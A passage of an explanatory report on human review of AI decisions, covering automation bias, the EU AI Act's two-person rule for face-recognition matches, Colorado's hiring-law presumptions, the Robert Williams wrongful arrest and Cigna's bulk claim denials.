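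Some simple arithmetic helps to reconcile these results. Suppose there are two possible answers, and a physician is right with probability p before seeing the AI. If the AI is wrong, the physician can only keep the right answer or give it up. If they give it up with probability s, their final accuracy on these cases is

p × (1 − s).

A physician who starts at 70% and abandons 26% of their right answers ends at 52%. If deciding first reduced the share they abandon to 10%, they would end at 63%. Resisting the AI would never raise them above 70%, because they don't know the answer to the remaining cases. Resistance also lowers accuracy when the AI works well. If the AI is right 90% of the time, a physician who never changes their mind stays at 70% instead of the 90% they would reach by always following it.

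Deciding first can help reviewers who know enough to judge a case but tend to defer to the AI, as may have happened in the 2021 experiment. It helps less when people find the task hard. Neither point explains why the group that answered first in the heart-sound study did worse. Perhaps giving a first answer took effort and left the physicians less willing to listen again, or perhaps they had learned from the AI's early success to treat a disagreement as their own mistake. The difference could also be due to chance. The overall 58% is about midway between the two groups' results, which suggests around 24 physicians in each. If individual scores varied by 20 to 25 percentage points, a gap of 13 would be close to the largest that chance could plausibly produce.

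The study is good reason not to rely on this method alone, particularly when an AI may fail completely, but it is weaker evidence that deciding first does harm. Radiologists using PRAIM's safety net also decided first, and they still rejected more than half of the alerts, so an early judgement doesn't stop people from disagreeing with an AI. The follow-up has to establish whether they rejected the right alerts.

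Recording a reviewer's first view makes automation bias measurable, and that view could also count as a separate vote. The usual design lets the reviewer replace it. If it counted as a vote, any conflict with the AI would go to an arbiter, as happens when software replaces the second reader. In the example, the physician's first answer would send 70% of the AI's errors to arbitration. The arbiter would have to decide at least 74% of those correctly to beat the 52% that the physician reached alone. An arbiter who is no better than the physician and has no new information would lower the result to 49%.

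## The European rule that two people must confirm a face match

Article 14(5) of the EU AI Act will prohibit an organisation that uses AI to identify people remotely from acting on a match until at least two people have separately verified and confirmed it. For example, a shopping centre might compare faces on its cameras with photos of people it has banned, if data protection law allows this at all. A guard there couldn't remove a customer just because the software reported a match.

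### What an overseer must be able to do

The rest of Article 14 applies to all high-risk AI systems, a category that includes software for credit scoring, hiring and remote biometric identification. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the people who oversee such a system must be able to understand its limits, watch for malfunctions, interpret and override its output, and stop the system safely. The company that supplies the system (the provider) can build in the means for this oversight or specify measures for the organisation that uses the system (the deployer).

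A person who can't override the system doesn't meet this standard. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026), a paper on penalties and oversight under the Act, stresses this point. It finds the same idea in the Commission's draft guidelines, under which adding a person doesn't take a system out of the high-risk class if that person can't overturn the output in practice.

Article 14 also requires that overseers be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, the only psychological bias the Act names. Awareness is a modest goal, and in Skitka's flight simulation it only partly protected students from the automated aid's mistakes. The duty would be hard to enforce, because an authority would need to know the right answer and what the reviewer would have decided without the AI.

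### What "separately" leaves open

The two-person rule covers systems that identify people, usually at a distance, by comparing their face or another bodily feature with a database. It doesn't cover a passport gate that only checks whether a traveller is the person in the passport.

Both reviewers have to confirm the match, so either can block the action by refusing. The Act requires them to confirm it "separately" but doesn't define that word, and how well the veto works depends partly on what it means.

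Recital 73 is one of the explanatory paragraphs that precede the Act's articles. As reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, it allows the two people to come from one or more organisations and to include the person operating the system. It also refers to separate verifications by different persons, so apparently each reviewer has to make their own comparison, and two signatures on one joint check wouldn't be enough.

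Requiring separate verification doesn't necessarily mean the votes must be blind. One guard might confirm the match aloud before a colleague glances at the same screen and agrees. A strict court might rule that this isn't separate verification, but the text gives little basis for that ruling. The operator is also a questionable choice as one of the two reviewers, because someone who has chosen the image, run the search and seen the score has already formed an expectation.

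Both reviewers need "the necessary competence, training and authority", but the Act sets no minimum test score. These terms most naturally mean the ability to compare faces, preparation for the task, and the power to stop the action by refusing to confirm the match. A guard who has completed a course may still be bad at comparing faces, and a talented junior may not dare to contradict a manager who has already confirmed the match.

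The EU or a member state can by law exempt law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum from the two-person requirement if it considers the requirement disproportionate. A police force can't exempt itself just because it is short of staff, but a country could drop the rule for the police, where a mistaken match can lead to an arrest, and still keep it for shopping centres.

Other limits on the police would remain. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview lists real-time remote identification by police in public places as a prohibited practice, although the Act allows narrow exceptions. For later searches of recorded footage, Article 26 forbids police from making decisions that harm a person's legal position based solely on the system's output. But a police force might be able to argue that a decision no longer rests solely on the output once a single officer has quickly approved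 it.

### A rule without its details

The two-person rule does not apply yet. The EU postponed it through the Digital Omnibus on AI, a law amending the AI Act that took effect on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

| Systems | Date when the high-risk rules apply |
|---|---|
| Stand-alone high-risk systems, including remote biometric identification | 2 December 2027 (originally 2 August 2026) |
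| High-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |
| Older systems intended for public authorities | August 2030 |
| AI in certain large EU databases, including those for border control | 31 December 2030 |

The last two dates appear in *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) by the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank. They matter here because public authorities run many of the largest face databases.

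The delay gives the EU time to explain what the rule means. In May 2026 the European Commission published its *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*, which aren't binding. Separate guidelines on how to meet the requirements will follow.

Technical standards will probably matter more in practice. If a company follows a harmonised European standard, authorities presume that it complies with the corresponding part of the Act. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) timeline, updated in October 2026, reports that the standards bodies had missed two deadlines and published only one of the standards for high-risk systems, the one on quality management.

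DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), a draft German standard on human oversight, became public in August 2026. Its table of contents lists a section on testing for automation bias, which would go further than the Act's wording that reviewers "remain aware" of that bias. For remote biometric identification, it also lists sections on reviewers' independence and competency, documentation, and the "technical prevention of unreviewed identification outputs". The last heading suggests that the software would hold back a match until people have reviewed it, as a human jury node does.

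The public could comment on the draft until 7 October 2026, and DIN sells it for €105.20 or more. This is an odd way to settle what "separately" means in a law that protects people from false identification, since few of those people will see the draft. In November, the EU's ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission for more openness, according to *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (European Ombudsman, 2026).

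### What a log can prove

Article 12 of the Act, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires high-risk systems to log events automatically. For remote biometric identification, the log must contain at least the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match, and the identity of the people who verified the result.

An investigator could therefore find out who is recorded as checking a match. The required entries don't include each person's vote, when they opened the images, or whether they already knew their colleague's answer. The start and end times cover the use of the system, so they don't show how long anyone looked at the images.

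*From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (2026) argues that, in general, a log can satisfy the duty to keep records and still fail to show that effective oversight was possible. Recital 73 is less demanding and suggests that automatically logging the separate verifications could be enough, so that the rule doesn't cause unnecessary delay. A deployer that wants proof of effective oversight would need a record closer to the loan panel's vote record. A separate draft standard on logging, CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), went out for comment in May 2026.

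Providers must keep the logs they control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*. Six months may be too short for police work, where an arrest can come long after a search.

### How often people get faces wrong

Most people recognise friends easily and overestimate how well they can compare strangers' faces. White and colleagues (2014) asked Australian passport officers to compare a photo with the person standing in front of them. The officers accepted 14% of photos that showed someone else and rejected 6% of genuine ones. On a related test of photo pairs, they did no better on average than untrained people. Individual officers scored anywhere from 57% to 95% on that test, so a deployer could not prove a reviewer's competence by job title alone.

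Reviewing the results of a search is harder. Face recognition systems can produce a list of candidates to narrow down potential targets (Noyes and Hill, *Automatic recognition systems and human computer interaction in face matching*). White and colleagues tested people on such lists in *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software* (2015). Passport officers who used the software in their daily work did about as well as students, and both groups made mistakes on about half the lists. Specialist facial examiners were 20 percentage points more accurate.

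The lists are hard because the software has removed the easy cases. When it searches millions of photos, it returns the people who look most like the person in the image, even if that person isn't in the database. A reviewer who gets a false match has to tell apart two people who may resemble each other more than most siblings do. A larger database makes such look-alikes more likely.

Phillips and colleagues (2018), a team from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology and several universities, compared different kinds of reviewers on 20 very difficult pairs of photos. The score is the chance that a reviewer rates a pair showing the same person as more similar than a pair showing different people, so guessing would score 50%.

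| Group | Median score |
|---|---|
| Forensic facial examiners | 93% |
| Facial reviewers, with less specialised training | 87% |
| Super-recognisers, people with exceptional natural ability | 83% |
| Fingerprint examiners | 76% |
| Students | 68% |

Averaging several people's independent ratings helped a great deal. The average rating of four examiners reached a median score of 100%, but the average of ten students reached only 88%, less than a typical examiner working alone. Choosing the right person was worth more than adding nine others. (The students also had much less time for each pair, so the table somewhat exaggerates the value of training.)

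The gains from averaging don't transfer directly to the European rule, which requires both reviewers to confirm the match. If one reviewer is certain of a match and the other slightly doubts it, the average may still favour a match, but under Article 14(5) the doubt should stop the action. Requiring both confirmations is safer for the person in the photo but ignores some of what the confident reviewer knows.

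According to Biometric Update's *Researchers find combination of human experts and algorithms most accurate*, a trained expert was also more accurate when paired with a computer than with another human. The experts in that comparison gave their ratings without seeing the algorithm's, whereas reviewers in a real search usually know that the software has found a match.

Several experiments have measured the effect of a displayed verdict. Fysh and Bindemann (2018), in *Human–Computer Interaction in Face Matching*, showed people pairs of faces already labelled as the same person or different people. Accuracy fell when the label was wrong. *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* reports an experiment in which candidates were randomly given high, medium or low confidence scores. Participants tended to find the candidate with the high score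 most similar to the culprit. The study's peer reviewers objected that all the participants were untrained, while forensic examiners compare faces feature by feature. The result is therefore weaker evidence about specialists, but shop guards are probably more like the participants.

### Good reviewers who agree with the machine

If ability matters so much, deployers should presumably select people who are good at recognising faces. *The influence of face recognition ability and race* (Dobolyi, Greenspan and colleagues, 2026) provides large-scale evidence on how such people differ from others. Nearly 4,000 participants took a standard face recognition test, according to CU Boulder Today's *Think a human reviewer can catch an AI mistake?* (2026). The researchers compared human similarity judgements with those of six commercial and open-source systems.

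The Lucy Family Institute's *Is AI better at recognizing faces than you are?* describes a study that used 329 standardised photos. People who were better at recognising faces agreed with the AI's judgements at least 15% more often, depending on the system. Agreement also sometimes depended on whether participants were comparing Black or white faces, but this pattern varied between systems. A reviewer who works well with one product may therefore be less suitable for its replacement.

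Dobolyi concludes that organisations need to measure people's skill at the task, as they would an AI model's. The large differences in ability support this advice. But the study measured people's agreement with algorithms, not how many false matches they caught. A skilled reviewer will often agree with a good algorithm because both are right, but a reviewer who judges similarity in the same way as the algorithm may also be fooled when it confuses two look-alikes.

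In *Convolutional neural net face recognition works in non-human-like ways*, Hancock, Somai and Mileva (2020) found that six commercial systems were more accurate than typical people, and that the same pairs of faces tended to be difficult for both. But the software also matched some pairs in which the researchers had altered one face to look like a different sex or race, a mistake people wouldn't have made. Human reviewers are therefore most useful for catching mistakes that look absurd to a person, and a second reviewer is likely to add less when the two faces really do look alike.

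### The arrest of Robert Williams

In October 2018 a thief took five watches worth $3,800 from a shop in Detroit. Kashmir Hill reported what followed in *Wrongfully Accused by an Algorithm* (2020), a New York Times article. In March 2019 a Michigan State Police image examiner compared a still from the shop's security video with a collection of 49 million photos. The search returned the driving licence photo of Robert Williams, who had nothing to do with the theft. The examiner's report stated in capital letters that the result was only a lead and not grounds for an arrest.

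Detroit police then put the licence photo in a line-up of six and showed the line-up to a security contractor for the shop. The contractor, who had seen the thief only on video, picked Williams from it. Police arrested him in front of his family in January 2020 and held him for about 30 hours. During questioning, Williams held the still next to his face, and a detective conceded that the computer seemed to have got it wrong.

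So a second person had already looked at the same images, and it didn't help. The line-up was another comparison between the same footage and the same licence photo, although it looked like new evidence from a witness. It was also biased against Williams, because the software had selected him for his resemblance to the man in the video. Anyone asked which of six people looked most like the thief would tend to choose him, whether or not he was guilty.

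Under Article 14(5), the contractor would probably not count as a competent and trained reviewer. A second forensic examiner who didn't know the first result would have had a better chance of catching the error. The still was dark and grainy and the thief wore a baseball cap, so a careful examiner might have refused to confirm any match. But if two photos look alike at that quality, further examiners will see the same resemblance.

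Checking where Williams was at the time of the theft would have been useful however much he looked like the thief. He later found a video he had posted on Instagram while driving home from work at about that time. A 2024 settlement with the city bars Detroit police from arresting someone solely because of a face search, or because of a line-up that directly follows one. Article 14(5) does not require separate evidence, so two reviewers who study the same bad photo would satisfy it.

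The case also shows that a six-month minimum for keeping logs can be too short. About ten months passed between the search and the arrest, so a log kept for only the minimum period would have been deleted by then.

### Whether the second check is worth its cost

The passport officers' error rates allow a rough estimate of what a second reviewer adds. Suppose a system reports 1,000 matches, 50 of them wrong, and each officer confirms 14% of the wrong ones and rejects 6% of the correct ones. The last row assumes that one wrong match in ten involves such a close look-alike that every officer confirms it, but keeps each officer's overall error rates the same.

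| Reviewers | Wrong matches confirmed (of 50) | Correct matches rejected (of 950) |
|---|---|---|
| One officer | 7.0 | 57 |
| Two officers with independent errors | 1.0 | 111 |
| Two officers fooled by the same look-alikes | 5.1 | 111 |

If the two officers' errors are independent, the second officer prevents six wrong confirmations and blocks 54 more correct matches. The second check is then worthwhile if acting on a wrong match is at least nine times as bad as losing a correct one. If the same look-alikes fool both officers, the second prevents only about two wrong confirmations, and the threshold rises to 28 times. Many people would accept even the higher threshold for an arrest. A shop that only wants to keep out a petty thief might not, though it could also reasonably decide against using face recognition for this.

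The labour is less of an obstacle. The second officer examines only the 900 matches that the first confirmed, which takes 75 hours at five minutes each. That is about 12 hours for each wrong confirmation prevented if errors are independent, or 39 hours with the look-alikes. Williams alone spent about 30 hours in custody. McClune (2026), in *Under the EU AI Act, the human in the loop*, similarly argues that oversight should cost a little at first and save much more later. The case for a second review is weaker for a live system that raises thousands of alerts a day, or at a border where people are queuing. The second reviewer there may start confirming matches automatically, and the money might be better spent on clearer images or a stricter matching threshold.

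A more basic objection is that reviewers may be worse than the software at comparing faces. Ahmed Abbasi, one of Dobolyi's co-authors, says the best AI is now as good as the best human experts, according to the Lucy Family Institute. If so, ordinary reviewers might reject more good matches than bad ones, as they do in the table. This is a reason to select reviewers by ability, but not to let the software act alone. Even an excellent system can receive a blurred image or search a database that doesn't contain the right person. A reviewer doesn't have to be better than the software at comparing faces to decline to confirm a match on those grounds.

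The rule sets a minimum number of confirmations but doesn't specify whether the deployer may ask a third officer when one confirms a match and the other refuses. If errors were independent, a fixed panel of three that needs two confirmations would confirm 5.3% of wrong matches and reject 1.0% of correct ones, better than a single officer on both counts.

But a deployer that wants a particular result could keep asking until two people agree. If it could ask up to five officers, 14.7% of wrong matches would get the two confirmations that the Act requires, slightly more than a single officer would confirm. To prevent this, the deployer has to fix the number of reviewers before anyone votes and log refusals as well as confirmations.

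## Hiring: when an employer must prove that the review was real

Colorado's law on automated decisions can require an employer to show what its reviewers did, but unlike the EU's two-person rule for confirming face matches, it doesn't set the number of reviewers. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, approved in May 2026, covers decisions from 1 January 2027 onwards about jobs, loans, housing and several other important services. Its main duties apply to organisations that let an AI output "materially influence" such a decision.

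### When a score counts as an influence

Under the statute, an output materially influences a decision if it is more than a minimal factor and affects the outcome, for example by scoring or ranking people. An employer could therefore argue that its manager saw a candidate's score and ignored it.

The Attorney General's rules, adopted on 19 November 2026, make this argument harder. *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof* (Staney, 2026), a recruiting newsletter, quotes the central provision. If a tool produces a score, rank or recommendation about a person, and the employer reviews that output "before or during the decision-making process", the rules presume that the output influenced the decision. The employer must then produce evidence that it did not.

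Under the August draft, the presumption applied only if the output was also consistent with the final outcome, according to *Colorado Releases Proposed Rulebook for AI Assisted Hiring and Employment Decisions*, an article by the employment law firm Fisher Phillips. In the adopted version, as Staney describes it, the employer can instead offer a decision that departs from the output as one kind of evidence. This is an improvement, because a ranking can shape a decision that doesn't follow it exactly. For example, a manager who hires the fourth of 200 ranked applicants may never have looked beyond the tenth.

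Crenshaw (2026), writing for the US Chamber of Commerce in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, asked the state to narrow the presumption to the statutory standard. The objection has some force, since seeing a score doesn't prove that it changed anything. But the statute expressly allows the Attorney General to adopt presumptions on this point, and a rejected candidate can't know what the manager read.

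The law has a larger gap because it excludes tools that people use solely to summarise or organise information for human review. If an AI summary omits a candidate's five years of relevant experience, the manager may reject the candidate without seeing a score. The mistake resembles the loan analyst's missing guarantee, but the law may not cover the tool that caused it.

### What can rebut the presumption

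In a hiring example from the adopted rules, a manager reviews work samples, interviews each candidate and also looks at the candidates' AI scores. The presumption applies, but the manager can probably rebut it with evidence of the review. A manager who hires the top name on a ranked list without looking at anything else can't rebut it.

Staney lists the kinds of evidence that count:

- The decision-maker independently reviewed substantial information other than the AI output.
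- They had the time reasonably necessary for that review.
- They had the authority to conduct their own review.
- They had expertise in the subject.
- The employer made a decision that was inconsistent with the output.

The last item is weaker evidence than it looks. As in the earlier example of the three loan reviewers, someone who rejects recommendations at random can disagree as often as someone who checks the file. A careful manager may also agree with an accurate tool nearly every time. A judgement the manager records before seeing the score, like the provisional vote suggested for the loan panel, would be more convincing.

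An AI score can also decide the outcome when the human review is thorough. The August draft of the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026) includes a sample notice to a rejected candidate, in which the AI score has the same weight as the scores from the employees who interviewed the candidate. Suppose three interviewers have time, expertise and plenty of information besides the AI score, and each gives candidate A 70 points and candidate B 80. If the AI gives A 90 and B 50, A gets the job with an average of 75 to B's 72.5, although every interviewer preferred B.

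An employer can accept the presumption that the law covers its tool, tell candidates about the tool and meet the law's other duties. This may be cheaper than documenting every decision well enough to rebut the presumption. If an employer does rebut it, the rejected candidate loses the law's right to an explanation and a second review, but can still sue for discrimination under other laws, because the presumption only determines whether this law covers the tool.

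### A second review after a rejection

When the law does apply, a rejected candidate must receive a plain-language account of the AI's role within 30 days. The candidate can then ask for "meaningful human review". Under the statute, the reviewer must have training and the authority to approve, change or override the decision, and must consider the available primary evidence. The reviewer also needs enough information to understand the output's purpose, limitations and main factors, and must not "default to the system output".

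The last requirement is hard to check because a reviewer who deferred to the AI and one who agreed with it after careful thought both confirm the rejection. According to Staney, the adopted rules help a little by prohibiting AI assistance during the review. The reviewer must read the application itself, not another model's summary of it.

The employer must confirm the request within 10 days and finish the review within 45. If the first notice arrives on day 30 and the candidate responds at once, the answer may come 75 days after the rejection, when someone else probably has the job. The statute also requires a review only "to the extent commercially reasonable". For many candidates, the review may be more useful for correcting the employer's data before they apply again.

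The August draft also required the reviewer, where feasible, to be independent of the original decision-maker and not that person's subordinate, according to the law firm Seyfarth. A small company that puts all three of its senior managers on the hiring panel may have nobody left who can independently review the panel's decision. It might do better to put two on the panel and keep the third available for reviews.

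It is uncertain when any of this will be enforced. Only the Attorney General can enforce the law, and employers usually get 60 days to correct a violation. Crenshaw reports that the state has promised to focus on "egregious and intentional violations". The AI company xAI sued over the law's predecessor in April 2026 (Mills, 2026, *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*), and a court order has put enforcement on hold until two weeks after the judge rules. The adopted rules were also not yet final as of 3 December. Even so, the statute requires employers to keep records for at least three years after each decision, and they can't recreate a reviewer's first impression later.

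### Tests of real involvement in Europe and California

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects. There are exceptions, such as when a contract requires such a decision. An employer might try to avoid the article by having someone click "approve", but European data protection regulators' guidelines, revised in 2018, require human oversight to be more than a token gesture. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data.

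California's rules also take effect on 1 January 2027. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) describes their three-part test of human involvement. The reviewer must know how to interpret and use the output, must analyse it along with any other relevant information, and must have authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis.

| Test | Authority | Time | Information | Competence |
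|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado, to rebut the presumption | To conduct their own review | As much as reasonably necessary | Substantial information besides the output | Expertise in the subject |
| Colorado, review after a rejection | To approve, change or override | Not listed | Primary evidence, and how the output came about | Training |
| EU regulators' guidelines | To change the decision | Not listed | All relevant data | Enough to change the decision |
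| California | To make or change the decision | Not listed | The output and other relevant information | Ability to interpret and use the output |

Only Colorado's test for rebutting the presumption lists time separately, although the other tests may imply it. Time is a useful criterion because an employer can measure it. A recruiter who reviews 200 applications in an hour has an average of 18 seconds for each, whatever their authority and training.

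The UK now has a looser definition. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision is solely automated if there is no "meaningful human involvement" in it. Anyone applying the test must consider how far the decision rests on profiling, the automated evaluation of characteristics such as a person's likely performance at work. The Act doesn't list requirements for the reviewer's authority, time, information or competence, though ministers can add detail through regulations. A UK employer therefore has more freedom than one in Colorado but less certainty about what counts as meaningful involvement.

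In California, a tool counts as automated decision-making technology only if the business uses its output without human involvement, so the rules don't cover a tool if the hiring panel reviewing its output meets the three-part test. In Colorado, the law applies to the same panel by default, and the employer has to argue that it shouldn't. California's rules also exempt smaller businesses that don't handle large amounts of personal data, while Colorado's law has no such threshold.

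The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, has moved closer to Colorado's position. In a December 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, it held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. An employer whose panels nearly always follow a vendor's ranking could face the argument that the ranking is itself an automated decision, even if a person signs every rejection.

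### Two Uber employees who had to agree

In April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal applied Article 22 to drivers whose accounts Uber had closed for suspected fraud. Software had flagged the drivers, but Uber argued that people made the decisions, because two members of its risk team had to agree before it closed an account.

Uber's panel of two employees with a unanimity rule didn't satisfy the court. Uber hadn't explained the employees' qualifications and knowledge, or shown that their involvement was much more than "purely symbolic". The court was therefore concerned mainly with their competence and what they had actually done, and the number of reviewers made little difference.

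The employees may have investigated each driver thoroughly, but Uber failed to prove it to the court. A record of each employee's vote, the evidence they examined and their reasons could have made Uber's case much stronger. It might instead have helped the drivers by showing that the second employee agreed within seconds.

### How people respond to biased recommendations

None of these laws guarantees that a reviewer with authority, time, information and training will notice a biased recommendation, and two large experiments give reasons to doubt that they will.

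In a University of Washington study, *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) asked 528 people to choose candidates for 16 occupations, in 1,526 hiring scenarios in total. The main candidates were equally qualified men of different races. Some participants worked without AI, while others received recommendations from a simulated AI that was neutral or favoured white or non-white candidates to different degrees.

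Participants chose white and non-white candidates at equal rates when they had no AI or a neutral one. When the AI favoured one group, participants did too, in up to 90% of cases when the bias was severe. Even participants who thought the recommendations were poor or unimportant could be influenced by them.

The researchers also tested a remedy by having some participants take an implicit association test before screening. The test uses reaction times to measure how strongly a person links a group with certain qualities. Participants who took it were 13% more likely to choose candidates who didn't fit common stereotypes about race and job status. That is a useful improvement for a short exercise, but far too small to offset a severely biased AI.

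Because the main candidates were equally qualified, a participant could have written an honest and specific reason for every choice, and an auditor who read a single file would have found nothing wrong. The bias appears only across many decisions. A panel choosing at random between equally qualified candidates would pick the AI's favoured group in 18 or more of 20 decisions only about once in 5,000 times. Real candidates are rarely so evenly matched, so an employer would need more cases and would have to account for differences in qualifications.

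The participants were volunteers recruited online, and professionals might do better. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested 1,400 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025, *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*). They made hiring and lending decisions with advice from an AI. The AI had two versions, one that discriminated and one designed to be fair.

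The professionals were as likely to follow the discriminatory AI as the fair one, so their oversight didn't prevent discrimination. Switching to the fair AI did make their choices less gender-biased, although their own biases still had an effect.

In follow-up interviews, participants put their company's interests ahead of fairness. The study also found that reviewers need clearer guidance on when to override the AI. This suggests that legal authority to disagree isn't enough if reviewers don't know which disagreements their employer wants. The experiment tested individual decisions, so it can't show how a panel would decide, but three colleagues with the same priorities would probably make many of the same mistakes.

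### Three interviewers and one ranking

Suppose a company in Colorado is hiring an accountant. An AI ranks 200 applicants, and the top ten go to a panel of a recruiter, the hiring manager and a senior accountant. All three see the ranking before they interview anyone, and they choose by majority vote.

Suppose the ranking is severely biased and each of the three panel members follows it 90% of the time, the highest rate in the Washington study. Even if they judged independently, a majority would depart from the ranking in only 2.8% of cases, compared with 10% for one person deciding alone. At least one member would object in 27.1% of cases, so the company would catch many more problems if a single objection sent the decision to someone who hadn't seen the ranking. The benefit would probably be smaller in practice because all three members see the same ranking.

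The panel also complicates the legal evidence, since the hiring example in Colorado's rules has a single manager. Suppose the senior accountant studies the work samples and prefers candidate B, while the recruiter and the manager glance at the ranking and vote for A. The file then contains one excellent review, by the person who was outvoted. To rebut the presumption convincingly, the company would need evidence about the two members who decided the outcome. It should also consider whether the recruiter has the expertise to judge an accountant's work.

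A detailed vote record could supply much of this evidence, but its parts are not equally useful.

| Part of the record | What it helps to prove | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Provisional choice saved before the ranking appears | The member had their own opinion | Whether that opinion was sound |
| Documents opened, with times | Other information was available, and for how long | Whether the member read it |
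| Reason that cites a work sample or an interview answer | The member knew the evidence | Whether the reason came after the choice |
| Role, training and power to decide | Formal authority and competence | Whether the member felt free to disagree |
| Earlier departures from the ranking | Disagreement was possible | Whether those departures were right |
| Name, signature and "approve" | Who voted | Whether any review took place |

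The provisional choice is probably the most valuable of these and is easy to collect. Here, the software would hide its ranking until each member had interviewed the ten candidates and saved their own. If all three had already put candidate A first, the software's ranking can hardly have persuaded them to choose A. If two of them switched to A after seeing it, the company would have evidence against itself that the ranking influenced the choice, and it should treat the tool as covered by the law.

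Written reasons are becoming less useful as evidence that a panel member reviewed a candidate. A language model can write a specific paragraph about any candidate in seconds, including details from a work sample the panel member never opened. The record should state whether AI helped write the reason. Short notes typed during the interview are better evidence than a polished explanation written the next day.

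The panel interviewed only ten applicants, so even a perfect record of its work can't rebut the presumption for the other 190. The ranking eliminated them before any panel member saw them, and the statute lists "constraining" a decision among the ways an output can influence it. For these applicants, the company would have to accept that the law applies or have a person read their applications too.

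At five minutes each, reading all 190 would take almost 16 hours. The senior accountant could check the tool faster by reading 20 of them, chosen at random, without seeing their scores. If 19 of the 190 deserved an interview, the sample would include at least one of them about 89% of the time. Reading the sample wouldn't give the other 170 applicants a human review, but it could show that the ranking is excluding good candidates before the panel meets.

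## How often insurance doctors, officials, judges and graders overrule the machine

In March 2023 the news organisation ProPublica reported, from internal company documents, that doctors at the US health insurer Cigna had denied more than 300,000 claims in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. In a trial in Wisconsin, a judge rejected a risk score's recommendation in about a quarter of cases. The doctors probably rubber-stamped the denials, but the judge's rejection rate doesn't show that the judge checked the recommendations.

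### How Cigna denied claims in bulk

Cigna's system, PxDx (short for "procedure-to-diagnosis"), used a list of tests and treatments and the illnesses for which the company would cover each one. Software checked each bill against the list. If the procedure matched the patient's diagnosis, Cigna could pay automatically. If it didn't, the claim went to a medical director, a doctor who works for the insurer, to sign the denial. Former employees told ProPublica that these doctors signed denials in batches without opening patient files, and one said it took "all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time."

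An ordinary denial, with a nurse's screening and a doctor's review, could cost a few hundred dollars, so Cigna had often found it cheaper to pay small claims. In 2014 it considered adding a nerve test to the list, expecting to deny 17,800 more claims a year and save $2.4 million, or about $135 per denial. The savings depended on speed, because an ordinary review of each claim would probably have cost more than that.

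Cigna disputes much of this account. It told ProPublica that PxDx was meant to speed up payment, and that it was "incorrect" to say doctors rejected claims without examining them. In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), a court filing that sets out both sides' positions in a lawsuit, Cigna's lawyers call the 1.2-second figure inaccurate. They say medical directors looked at the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information before approving a denial. Cigna (2025) also denies that PxDx is an "algorithm". According to a company statement in Hilton's *Plaintiff drops out of lawsuit accusing Cigna of improperly rejecting claims*, only a small subset of services goes through PxDx.

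The workload casts doubt on Cigna's account even without the 1.2-second figure. According to an internal spreadsheet, one medical director denied 121,000 claims in January and February 2022. A full-time doctor works about 320 hours in two months, so even a doctor who did nothing else would have less than ten seconds per claim.

If a mismatch between two codes needs no medical judgement, the list determines the outcome and the doctor's signature implies a judgement that nobody made. This is still Cigna's best defence, because a quick signature then does no harm if the list is right. The codes also leave out information, and two former Cigna doctors complained that the claims they received lacked basic details such as the patient's gender.

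One patient's appeal shows how much the choice of a second reviewer can matter. Cigna refused to pay $350 for a blood test that had confirmed Nick van Terheyden's vitamin D deficiency. A second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because van Terheyden's records showed no earlier deficiency, although his doctor had discovered it through this test. An outside doctor then reviewed the record and found the test justified, and Cigna paid. This is a single case that journalists chose. Cigna estimated that only 5% of patients would appeal a PxDx denial, so a low number of successful appeals would be poor evidence that the denials were right.

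### Whether pushing the button counts as deciding

Patients sued Cigna in California in July 2023. Under their health plans, a medical director was supposed to decide whether care was medically necessary. Cigna argued that it had met this requirement because doctors used the PxDx algorithm. The US District Court for the Eastern District of California rejected this reading in its *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants’ Motion to Dismiss* (2025). In the court's view, the plan's wording doesn't allow an algorithm to decide while a doctor merely "pushes the button".

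The court was interpreting the plan. It made no finding about what the doctors did, because a court at that stage assumes that the patients' factual claims are true. It dismissed their claims for unpaid benefits because they hadn't identified the plan terms that covered their treatment. It let some of them continue with claims that Cigna had breached its duty to plan members and violated California's unfair competition law. Three of the six patients couldn't join those claims, because Cigna had submitted evidence that PxDx never handled their bills and they had no evidence to the contrary. Patients usually can't see how an insurer reached its decision. A vote record showing when each doctor opened and signed each file would settle much of the dispute.

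The case has not yet gone to trial, which the court earlier set for 30 November 2027. According to the parties' *Joint Stipulation* (2026), filed in August, two named patients remained in the case and Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents. The parties proposed a deadline of 29 October for the patients to ask the court to let them represent a wider class. A similar lawsuit is under way in Connecticut.

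State law may change insurers' practice sooner. California already required a licensed physician, competent in the relevant clinical issues, to make denials on medical grounds, and the patients rely on that rule. Its Physicians Make Decisions Act, in force since January 2025, expressly applies the principle to AI. An Arizona law passed in 2025, which takes effect in July 2026, requires a medical director to review each such denial individually and use independent medical judgement. That should rule out signing 50 denials with one click, but it is less clear whether it rules out signing them one by one within a minute.

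### Job centres in Poland and police in Spain

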